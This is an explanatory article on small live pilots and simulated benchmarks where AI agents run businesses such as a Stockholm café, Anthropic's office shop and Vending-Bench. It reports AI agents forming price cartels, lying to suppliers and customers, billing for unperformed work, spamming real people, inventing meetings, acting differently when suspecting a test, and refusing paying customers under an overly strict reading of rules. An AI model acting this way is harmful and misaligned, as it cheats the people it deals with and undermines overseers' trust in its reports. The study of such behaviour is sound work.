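# Small live pilots of AI operators: testing whether an AI can carry real responsibilities

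## What an AI operator pilot is

An AI operator pilot is a small trial that puts an AI system in charge of a real business, or one function of it, to see how it handles money, staff and customers. Nearly all of these trials date from 2025 and 2026. AI companies, start-ups and a few hobbyists have run them in an office shop, a boutique, a café and many online businesses.

A café run by an AI agent named Mona opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, gave Mona a budget of $21,000 and brief instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details. Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini model, set up the electricity and internet connection, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and secured permits for outdoor seating. Baristas served customers and took instructions from Mona over Slack. The agent also bought 6,000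 napkins, four first-aid kits, 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in anything on the menu. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects a memory limit was the cause. Once an old order drops out of the model's "context window", the agent has no record of having placed it.

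### The terms

A system like Mona is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language model cannot buy anything on its own, so engineers run it in a loop. Software gives the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes out an action, such as an order to a wholesaler, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the record. The model then takes in the longer record and picks its next step. A language model that runs in such a loop, using tools and seeing the results, is an **agent**. Everything around the model (the instructions, the tools, the memory, the reminders and any other agents that share the work) is the **scaffold**.

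The **context window** is the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. Running a shop or a café soon generates more text than will fit, and the model loses whatever falls outside the window unless the scaffold saves it and brings it back. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial in which the model Claude ran a small office shop, the agent had note-keeping tools for this reason. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, the public log of a tiny online business, the agent's only memory between work sessions is a set of plain text files. If Petersson is right, the 3,000 gloves are evidence about the scaffold as much as about the model, and better note-keeping might have prevented them.

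An **AI operator** is an agent with continuing charge of a business or function, and with money and tools to act on its own decisions. An agent that only books one flight would not count. OpenAI also used the name Operator for a product that carries out tasks on websites, as Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI Unveils 'Operator' AI for Performing Web Tasks* (2025). AI developers often use "operator" to mean a business that builds a product on their model. In that sense, the operator of the Stockholm café would be Andon Labs, but in the sense used for pilots it is the AI agent, Mona.

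The **mandate** is the written goal and limits that an AI operator receives at the start. Mandates vary widely. When the start-up Bottleneck Labs gave an agent a working iPhone app in July 2026, the whole prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent at Running Unattended has a target of $10,000 in revenue within 60 days on a $100 budget, and its mandate forbids fake reviews, spam and pretending that a human is behind the business. Adding rules doesn't always improve conduct. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial in which Andon Labs required businesses to deliver within 24 hours. OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra interpreted the deadline too strictly and refused people who were ready to pay. One of them was an actor who plays Santa and was free before the deadline.

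A **live pilot** is a trial of an AI operator with real money, real customers and real consequences, kept small by a limit on time or budget. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs describes a pilot in which an agent ran an iPhone app for 24 hours. The agent had an unlocked computer, an email address, a current account holding $250 and a payment card holding $100. It made 1,129 tool calls. At the end, the balance was $250.50, and the app had gone from 61 users to 66 but had made no new revenue.

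### Three meanings of "handling responsibilities"

People who ask whether an AI can handle responsibilities may be asking whether it can do tasks such as choosing stock, setting prices, answering customers and drawing up a rota. They may be asking whether it has the authority to spend money without permission and tell employees what to do. Or they may be asking whether it can be held accountable. If a café fails to pay its baker, for example, somebody has to put the matter right and, if necessary, answer for it in court.

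The trials measure competence most directly, and it varies from task to task, as it did with Mona's permits and napkins. People grant authority, and they can grant only part of it or take it back. For example, they can set up an approval gate, where a human must agree before the AI operator's decision takes effect. So an agent may do nearly all of a manager's work while holding hardly any of a manager's power. The reverse is also possible, and it happened in one of the early experiments.

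Answerability does not move to the AI in the same way. An AI system is not a legal person, so it has no property to lose and cannot enter a contract in its own name. Organisers run into this as soon as they open a bank account. A human set up the accounts for Running Unattended because an AI legally could not. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, the start-up Skyfall AI plans to buy a small software or online retail company and have its AI run pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while humans sign the acquisition documents, arrange the banking and file the taxes. Those human duties also identify the people whom a creditor, a tax office or an injured customer would pursue.

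The wording of a mandate can hide who is responsible when something goes wrong. Anthropic's instructions described Claude as the "owner" of a vending machine that would "go bankrupt" if its balance fell below zero, but any real debt would have belonged to the humans and companies behind the shop. In a later trial, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each. The company reports in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) that the agent running on Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not performed. The agent had done the task, though badly, and had the authority to send bills, but Bottleneck Labs had to void the invoices and disable the accounts.

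According to Faisal, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf during the Andon Labs trial, and it filed 21 requests for human help. This was a poor way to make money, but the refusals were arguably legally sound because clicking "I agree" commits someone to the terms, and the model cannot be that person.

### Between a benchmark and ordinary deployment

Most of what the public hears about AI ability comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that a computer can grade. Some benchmarks test whether an AI can run a business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models manage a simulated vending machine for a simulated year, and the score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs. At the other extreme, a company simply puts an AI to work and keeps using it if the results are satisfactory. A live pilot falls between the two. *Open-World Evaluations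 for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful account of this middle ground.

They arrange testing methods along a gradient, from single questions and answers to open-ended chat, then agent tasks scored only on the outcome, then agent tasks whose logs researchers also examine. The last step is what they call **open-world evaluation**, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, messy, real-world tasks and researchers judge it mainly by closely reading what it did. They argue that this is worth the effort because benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train towards, which can inflate scores. An able agent can also fail a benchmark for a trivial reason, such as a CAPTCHA (the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots).

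Five dimensions separate open-world evaluations from other tests. The table applies them to live pilots and adds ordinary deployment for comparison.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Live pilot | Ordinary deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness: are there live users, services or platforms? | No, a closed test environment | Yes | Yes |
| Complexity and duration | Work that would take a person minutes or hours | Many linked decisions over days, weeks or months | No planned end |
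| Number of tasks | A large suite | One business or a few | As many as the company finds useful |
| Human intervention | Humans set up the test and then stay out | Humans may step in, and ought to record it | Humans step in whenever the business needs it |
| Method of judging | One automatic score | Logs and accounts, which people read closely | Sales, costs and complaints |

Kapoor and colleagues classify by the overall pattern, not by any single row. They also warn that "not every agent deployment is an evaluation". Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser had real effects in a real setting, but its aim was to fix the flaws. They count such work as an evaluation only if somebody documents the agent's role systematically and in public. Their examples of open-world evaluations also include some that stay within a closed environment, such as a long livestream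 of Claude playing a Pokémon game.

The terms "live pilot" and "open-world evaluation" overlap but don't mean the same thing. A trial with real stakes is a live pilot, but it is an evaluation only if it is studied carefully. For example, if a firm lets an AI run a shop for a month and then publishes only one sales figure, it has run a live pilot, but outsiders can learn very little from it.

An intervention is any human act during a pilot that corrects, rescues, prompts or replaces a decision of the AI operator. Intervening would be cheating in a benchmark, but Kapoor and colleagues allow it when the obstacle is unrelated to the ability being tested, and they intervened in their own experiment, in which an agent published an app in Apple's App Store. They want to find the upper limit of what agents can do under favourable conditions, because what is barely possible today may soon be common.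 A business owner deciding whether to put an agent in charge instead wants to know how often it will go wrong in normal operation. The same pilot can serve both purposes only if its organisers record every intervention.

### From "AI CEOs" to live pilots

Newspapers were reporting on an AI in charge of a company before the technology could support it. In the late summer of 2022, NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, named a "virtual humanoid robot" called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive. *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed firm* (Cheng, 2022) reports that the AI team that included Tang Yu had helped with more than 300,000 pending matters, issued nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, and managed 90 percent of the company's leave review. This is a lot of office administration, but it is hardly the work of a chief executive. The head of NetDragon's digital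 human programme told Cheng that Tang Yu still needed to gather data for a long time before it could learn and decide independently.

Dictador, a Polish drinks company best known for rum, appointed a humanoid robot named Mika as CEO in August 2022, according to Dixit (2023) in *Meet Mika*. Mika's main job was to choose artists to design bottles, while humans still made decisions such as hiring and firing. In *Polish spirits company appoints AI as CEO*, Morris (2023) called the appointment a PR stunt but thought it worth some attention because companies would soon leave more decisions to AI.

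Skubis and Wodarski (2024) compared the two robots and found that both required human oversight. They also credit Tang Yu with significantly improving NetDragon's stock market value. That claim is hard to accept because Tang Yu's maker said it could not yet make independent decisions, and share prices move for many reasons. PYMNTS better describes both robots as decision-support tools, with human executives still making the major decisions. Both robots had the full title, but Tang Yu did only some tasks and Mika did fewer.

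The next experiment reversed the arrangement. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, a designer named Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100 to turn into as much money as possible, as fast as possible, without breaking the law. Fall promised to act as its link to the physical world and do everything it said except manual labour. Fortune (2023) reports that GPT-4 had him set up Green Gadget Guru, a website about eco-friendly products that would earn commission on sales. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* calls the affair "a modern-day Icarus tale", with viral fame and backlash, and Futurism later concluded that the business had not worked out.

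GPT-4 had a kind of authority here, because Fall had promised to obey it, but it did almost none of the tasks. It also wasn't an agent, since it could not register a domain, see the sales figures or act while Fall slept. Even a profit would have been hard to interpret, because Fall's labour and sudden fame also contributed to the business.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a stricter test that July. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) argued that language models had almost passed the computer scientist Alan Turing's 1950 test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, and that the test had revealed little about what AI could achieve. Suleyman suggested giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design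 products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human would still approve various points, open the bank account and sign any agreements.

Later pilots kept two features of Suleyman's proposal: the AI does the work while a person provides the signature, and results are measured in money. This measure is easy to read, but it leaves open what counts as a good result. Few human shopkeepers could multiply their capital by ten in a few months, so an AI that failed Suleyman's test might still be a competent manager. Suleyman thought a system that could pass might be as little as two years away, and that there should be a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone released one.

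No such pause came. In the spring of 2025, a little under two years later, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude running Anthropic's office shop, on a far smaller scale than Suleyman had imagined. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how that experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within about a year. One of those stores had a three-year lease. Others, including Bottleneck Labs and the anonymous human behind Running Unattended, began their own pilots in 2026.

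At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial whose name recalls Suleyman's target. Three of the strongest models then available each founded five businesses, with $1,000 in capital for each business. By Faisal's account, the fifteen businesses made twelve sales in 77 hours and lost a total of $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

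## Rehearsing in simulated businesses

Andon Labs tested models on a simulated vending machine well before it let them found real companies. In 2024 its co-founder Lukas Petersson wanted to know whether a model could keep a business going through a long series of decisions, which few benchmarks measured at the time. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of one of his talks, a whole company seemed too ambitious, but a vending machine seemed a manageable place to start.

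Several months of simulated trading take five to ten hours, and nobody suffers if the agent wastes its stock or insults a supplier. Researchers can also restart the same business from the same balance to see how much of a result was luck, which the owner of a real shop cannot do. Simulation saves less money than it seems to, because it still incurs model usage fees. When Bottleneck Labs ran seven models in live businesses for 72 hours, the agents spent about $2,800 on model usage and only $360 on real transactions.

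### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. The agent pays a daily fee of $2 to operate the machine. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee ten days in a row. The agent can read the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word) and has note-keeping tools for anything older.

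To get stock, the agent searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. These are real companies, but another model, GPT-4o, writes their replies using information about them online. The agent orders by sending quantities, a delivery address and an account number, and the goods arrive a few days later. A second agent stands in for a human worker, filling the machine, setting the prices and collecting the cash on the first agent's instructions. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

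A formula determines how much the simulated customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 2, for example, a price 10 percent above the reference cuts expected sales by about 20 percent. The software adjusts this estimate for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer. It then adds random noise and caps sales at the number of items in the machine.

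The final score is net worth, which counts cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Buying goods therefore doesn't raise the score, but an agent can look solvent with a storeroom full of drinks it will never sell.

The models in the first results, from February 2025, are long out of date. Each ran five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average net worth of $2,218, and OpenAI's o3-mini was second with $907. The other seven models averaged between $274 and $594, and four of them ended with less than they started with. Results varied widely between runs. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs and sold nothing in its worst one.

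One person with no prior knowledge of the task also did the agent's job for five hours and reached $844. Backlund and Petersson expected humans to vary much less than models, but they tested only one. The person's five hours covered only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average, so part of Sonnet's lead may reflect a longer run.

On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended. Many collapses began when an agent tried to restock on the morning of an expected delivery, assuming the goods had arrived, and failed because they came later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent described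 its actions for about 1,300 messages without carrying them out.

Full memory did not explain these breakdowns. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its own did. Across nine models, the correlation between the date memory filled up and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

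### The current scores

Vending-Bench 2, the year-long successor, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Unsold stock no longer counts towards the score. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that the models know their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms conceal which model is which.

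The best score has risen quickly. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism. The table gives the figures Andon Labs published on 24 September 2026 in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Did not take part |
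| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Did not take part |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

OpenAI's models hold the first two places, and Sol won three of the four Arena games. The order below them is less certain. The Andon Labs leaderboard gives Opus 5's average a margin of plus or minus $2,094, which is more than the gap between Opus 5 and either of the two models below it. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's score, though that figure does not come from a person playing the simulation.

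Newer models do not always score higher. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a sharper fall from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it often left its machine mostly empty. It did better when the testers lowered its reasoning effort. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the context window, so the scaffold had to condense older material more often and lost detail. If so, memory matters more for this model than it seemed to in 2025.

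### Twenty machines and an amusement park

Running a single vending machine with invented customers is a weak test of management. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 machines at factories, campuses, housing blocks, shops and offices for 180 simulated days. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. Stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and each expired item sold brings a fine of 1,000 yuan.

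The demand model draws on six months of sales records from 99 real machines. Each product in a machine has an attraction, roughly as follows:

attraction = b × √F × min(1, q/5) × (r/p)^ε × E

Here b is the product's popularity at that machine, F is how full the machine is, and q is the number of units on the shelf. The price is p, the reference price is r, and ε is the price elasticity, which is between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the type of site. E accounts for weather and holidays. Each shopper either buys nothing or chooses a product with probability proportional to its attraction. When ε is 3, a price 10 percent above the reference lowers a product's attraction by about a quarter.

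Shi and colleagues checked the model against eight weeks of sales that they had held back. The model's total sales came within 0.7 percent of the real figure. Its error for weekly sales at single machines was 47 percent, compared with 56 percent from carrying forward the previous four weeks. They did not test the response to prices, and they chose the elasticities themselves. AutoVend is therefore better evidence about stocking and restocking than about whether an agent could price well in a real market.

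It also includes a baseline that Vending-Bench lacks, a fixed program that follows textbook inventory rules. The program ended with 210,970 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three of its runs and averaged 309,350. The other four models (GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3) averaged between 91,520 and 148,430 and never beat the program. All fifteen runs made money, so a business owner who checked only whether an agent was profitable would have missed that this simple program did better than most of the agents.

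Growth slowed between the early and late months in 13 of the 15 runs. Some mistakes in the logs resemble the Stockholm café's purchase of surplus gloves. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times, and it bought 80 more units of a product that was not selling, although the warehouse already held 2,158. DeepSeek's agent paid for a visit to a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan in gross profit since the day before. These results come from three runs per model in one simulated world, so the ranking could change under other conditions.

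In late 2025, Skyfall AI, the start-up that plans to buy a company for its AI to run, built a different test called Mini Amusement Parks. The player designs and runs a theme park, which requires spatial planning as well as the usual decisions about money. Human players outperformed the leading agents of the time by 6.5 times on the easy setting and 9.8 times on the medium one. Those agents are now about a year old, so the size of the gap today is unclear.

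### Lying and price-fixing

High-scoring models have repeatedly cheated in these simulations. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then reported that some of this behaviour had returned in Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price. In further business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

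In an Arena round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight (Сизов, 2026). When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the "management" address and demanded a penalty. Management sent the same noncommittal reply to every report and never intervened.

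The September models did not collude, but Andon Labs found that all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments, which it had made a written policy.

Cheating does not reliably make a model more money. Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in its five Arena runs, and it finished last, behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude. The instructions partly explain the cheating, since they tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's work for Anthropic, also quotes an Arena prompt containing a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. But instructions in live pilots can be just as blunt, such as Bottleneck Labs' order to grow a business as much as possible.

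### Suspecting a test

The models often write in their reasoning that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer's refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 noted that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices, and then did so. At other times it declined because it expected the simulation to punish collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, more often gave ethical reasons for staying honest.

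Suspecting a test could therefore distort the results, because a model may behave worse than usual if it thinks nobody is getting hurt, or better if it thinks somebody may be grading it. People bluff at poker without lying to their bank, and a model that cheats only in games might likewise be safe in a real shop, provided it could always tell the two apart. We can't tell from the reasoning in the logs how the same model would have treated customers it believed were real. Andon Labs has a more worrying guess about Fable 5, which refused to commit insurance fraud but was willing to collude. It guesses that the model's limits may depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it would do.

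Live trials give some reason to doubt that real stakes would restrain the models. In Bottleneck Labs' pilot, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. The recipients were real people, although the agent may still have treated the exercise as a test.

### From simulated scores to live results

No published study appears to have compared the same models' scores in matched simulated and live businesses. Such a study would need the same model version, scaffold and type of business in both settings, and enough live runs to separate skill from luck.

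Andon Labs tests AI agents in both simulated and real businesses. In simulated runs in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its starting balance on average. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported that no agent running the company's real vending machines had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. The agents handled small tasks well but often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered "Happy Hour" credits that amounted to a loan on terrible terms. Anthropic's office shop lost money in its first months.

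The original Vending-Bench could not have exposed that weakness, because it used a formula to generate demand, so there were no customers to haggle or ask for favours. Version 2 lets customers demand refunds, but other gaps remain. The agents pay for restocking in AutoVend, but the staff never stock the wrong machine. No regulator investigates the Arena's cartels, and suppliers cannot sue over unpaid goods. Other agent benchmarks do little to fill the gap. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 of them and found that only 1.4 percent of the examples concerned management, although 88 percent of managers' work is digital. Interpersonal skills were largely absent.

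Even an apparent match between simulated and live rankings can mislead. GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench 2, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in Make Me a Million-Bench, the live trial of fifteen businesses. Faisal reports that it won with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales, after spending only $65 per business on advertising. The trial lasted 77 hours, and the agent that did the least also lost the least money. In a simulated year with a daily fee, the same caution would lead to bankruptcy.

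Petersson now proposes turning the operating histories of Andon Labs' real cafés and shops into repeatable tests. These tests would use real customers' requests, but the histories don't show how those customers would have reacted if a new agent had given a different answer.

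## Project Vend, the office shop run by Claude

Andon Labs built the first version of Project Vend in about three days. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space in 2026 that they had reused most of the Vending-Bench code and replaced the simulated sales with a real shop. The shop, in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop for about a month in the spring of 2025. Anthropic's staff called the agent Claudius.

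Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could work for days or weeks without human help, because a model that needs frequent help is less useful to a business. An office snack shop is one of the simplest businesses, so the company reasoned that if Claude couldn't run one, AI managers for anything larger were still some way off.

### What Claudius could decide

Claudius's mandate, only a few lines long, was to stock popular products from wholesalers and make a profit without going bankrupt. It included the size of the machine and the storeroom so that Claudius would not order far too much. Anthropic also told Claudius that it could sell more unusual things than snacks and drinks, which later proved very important. The business was worth roughly $1,000 at the start, according to Inc.

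Claudius could search the web for products and suppliers, talk to customers on Slack, and change prices on the checkout system. It could also use email to contact wholesalers and ask for physical help. It kept its balances and cash-flow projections in notes. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee but answered questions for free, so Claudius had some reason to use human labour sparingly.

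Claudius's email tool could not send real emails. Its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Lewis-Kraus describes the rerouting as a precaution in *What Is Claude?*. The rerouting meant that people saw every order Claudius placed, but nobody had to approve its prices, discounts or promises to customers, which caused its worst losses.

### A month of trading

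Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When somebody asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. When an employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Anthropic's staff started making dangerous requests as soon as they could talk to Claudius, and it refused to provide methamphetamine, broadswords or instructions for making harmful substances.

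The founders of Andon Labs had expected Claudius to study the sales data, buy more of the snacks that sold well and try new ones. They hadn't designed the shop for special orders, but customers could message the shopkeeper and soon found that asking for strange things was more fun than buying crisps. Lukas Petersson told Latent Space that he had hoped for an entrepreneur, which might stock a requested item if five other people wanted it too. Claudius behaved more like an assistant and tried to get whatever anyone asked for.

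One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and then other employees wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus reports that cube sales on one day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17 percent. If the shop was worth about $1,000 that morning, it lost around $170 that day. Inc. reports that it ended with a net worth of around $770, so one day of bad pricing may explain most of the month's loss.

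Claudius also missed easy profits. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. That sale would have made up more than a third of the month's loss. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, increasing Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up.

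Claudius's discounts were harder to stop. Customers talked it into many discount codes, and it let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some things away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, which was effectively a general price cut because, as one of them objected, they were "99% of your customers". An item that Claudius bought for $3 and priced at $4 would make no profit after the discount. Claudius agreed that the employee had made an excellent point and announced a plan to end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic counted learning and memory among the shop's main difficulties.

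### The days when Claudius claimed to be a person

On 31 March 2025, Claudius said it had discussed restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another company to do the restocking. It claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*. Lewis-Kraus reports that it also claimed to have phoned Andon Labs' main office to complain. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, had to explain that there was no main office.

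The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which security staff told it that somebody had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. Claudius repeated this story to staff and went back to selling snacks.

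Anthropic does not know what set this off or why it stopped. The company concedes that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack when it had been told it was using email, but it does not claim that this was the cause. The false note is worrying because Claudius relied on its notes to know what had happened in the business. An invented entry could affect its decisions long after the conversation that produced it, and a monthly profit figure would not have revealed the problem.

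### Anthropic's verdict

Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" if it were moving into the office vending business. It still thought that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because it believed that better instructions and business tools would fix many of the failures and that the models were improving quickly. It also noted that companies would not need a perfect AI manager, only one that did about as well as a human for less money.

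The prediction about instructions and tools was one that Anthropic could test, and it spent the rest of 2025 doing so.

### Phase two

Anthropic reported the results on 18 December 2025. It had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", had a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add defences against manipulation.

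Several changes gave Claudius better information. It got customer relationship management software to keep track of customers, suppliers and orders. Its inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss by accident. It could use a web browser to compare suppliers and check delivery times. It could also set itself reminders and send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered their goods. It still could not pay for anything itself, and a human checked each purchase.

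Anthropic thought that one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before replying to a request. In phase one, it had often replied at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but they were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters" because procedures and checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes. They suited Claudius particularly well because it could forget a lesson within days but still follow a rule that appeared in its instructions every time.

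Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius had been a single agent jumping between as many as ten Slack conversations with customers. Andon Labs split it into parallel branches, each with the history of its own conversation and some shared memory.

A second agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise so that Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Clothius had its own design tools, and many of its products made a decent profit, although it sold the company's own branded hats very cheaply for reasons Anthropic could not explain. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought to put logos on them in-house. Anthropic attributes part of this success to the clear division of work.

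Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as phase two went on. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the system and replaced the model. Staff also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

### The AI chief executive

The most ambitious addition was a manager for Claudius, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back on a Slack channel where the two agents discussed strategy. Andon Labs had instructed Seymour to put profit first. Seymour told Claudius that it must approve every financial decision and that no price could have a margin under 50 percent. In a message telling Claudius to "Build the empire", Seymour also misstated the gap between current revenue and the quarterly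 target by about $64.

Anthropic's figures show what happened after Seymour arrived.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80 percent |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers | Seymour approved about eight for each one it refused |

The drop in discounts may not have saved the shop money, because refunds and credits replaced them. A discount gives up part of the price, while Anthropic counted each refund or credit as a total loss of revenue. Suppose the shop had been giving 50 discounts a month worth $2 each and 10 refunds worth $10 each, at a cost of $200. With 80 percent fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost would rise to $320. If it had started with 100 discounts and two refunds, the cost would fall from $220 to $100. Anthropic published the proportions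 without the underlying numbers, so the net effect is unclear. The company suspected that the business began making money despite its chief executive.

Seymour approved eight requests for each one it refused. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800. According to Backlund, Seymour would start out tough about margins, Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held the same view.

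A supervisor is useful only when it notices mistakes that the worker misses. If two reviewers each wrongly approve one bad request in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both approve only one in 25. One in five still gets through if they make exactly the same mistakes. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model. Different instructions made them disagree some of the time, as the refusals show, but Anthropic found that Seymour missed many of the same problems as Claudius. Seymour also heard customers' excuses from Claudius, which had already found them convincing.

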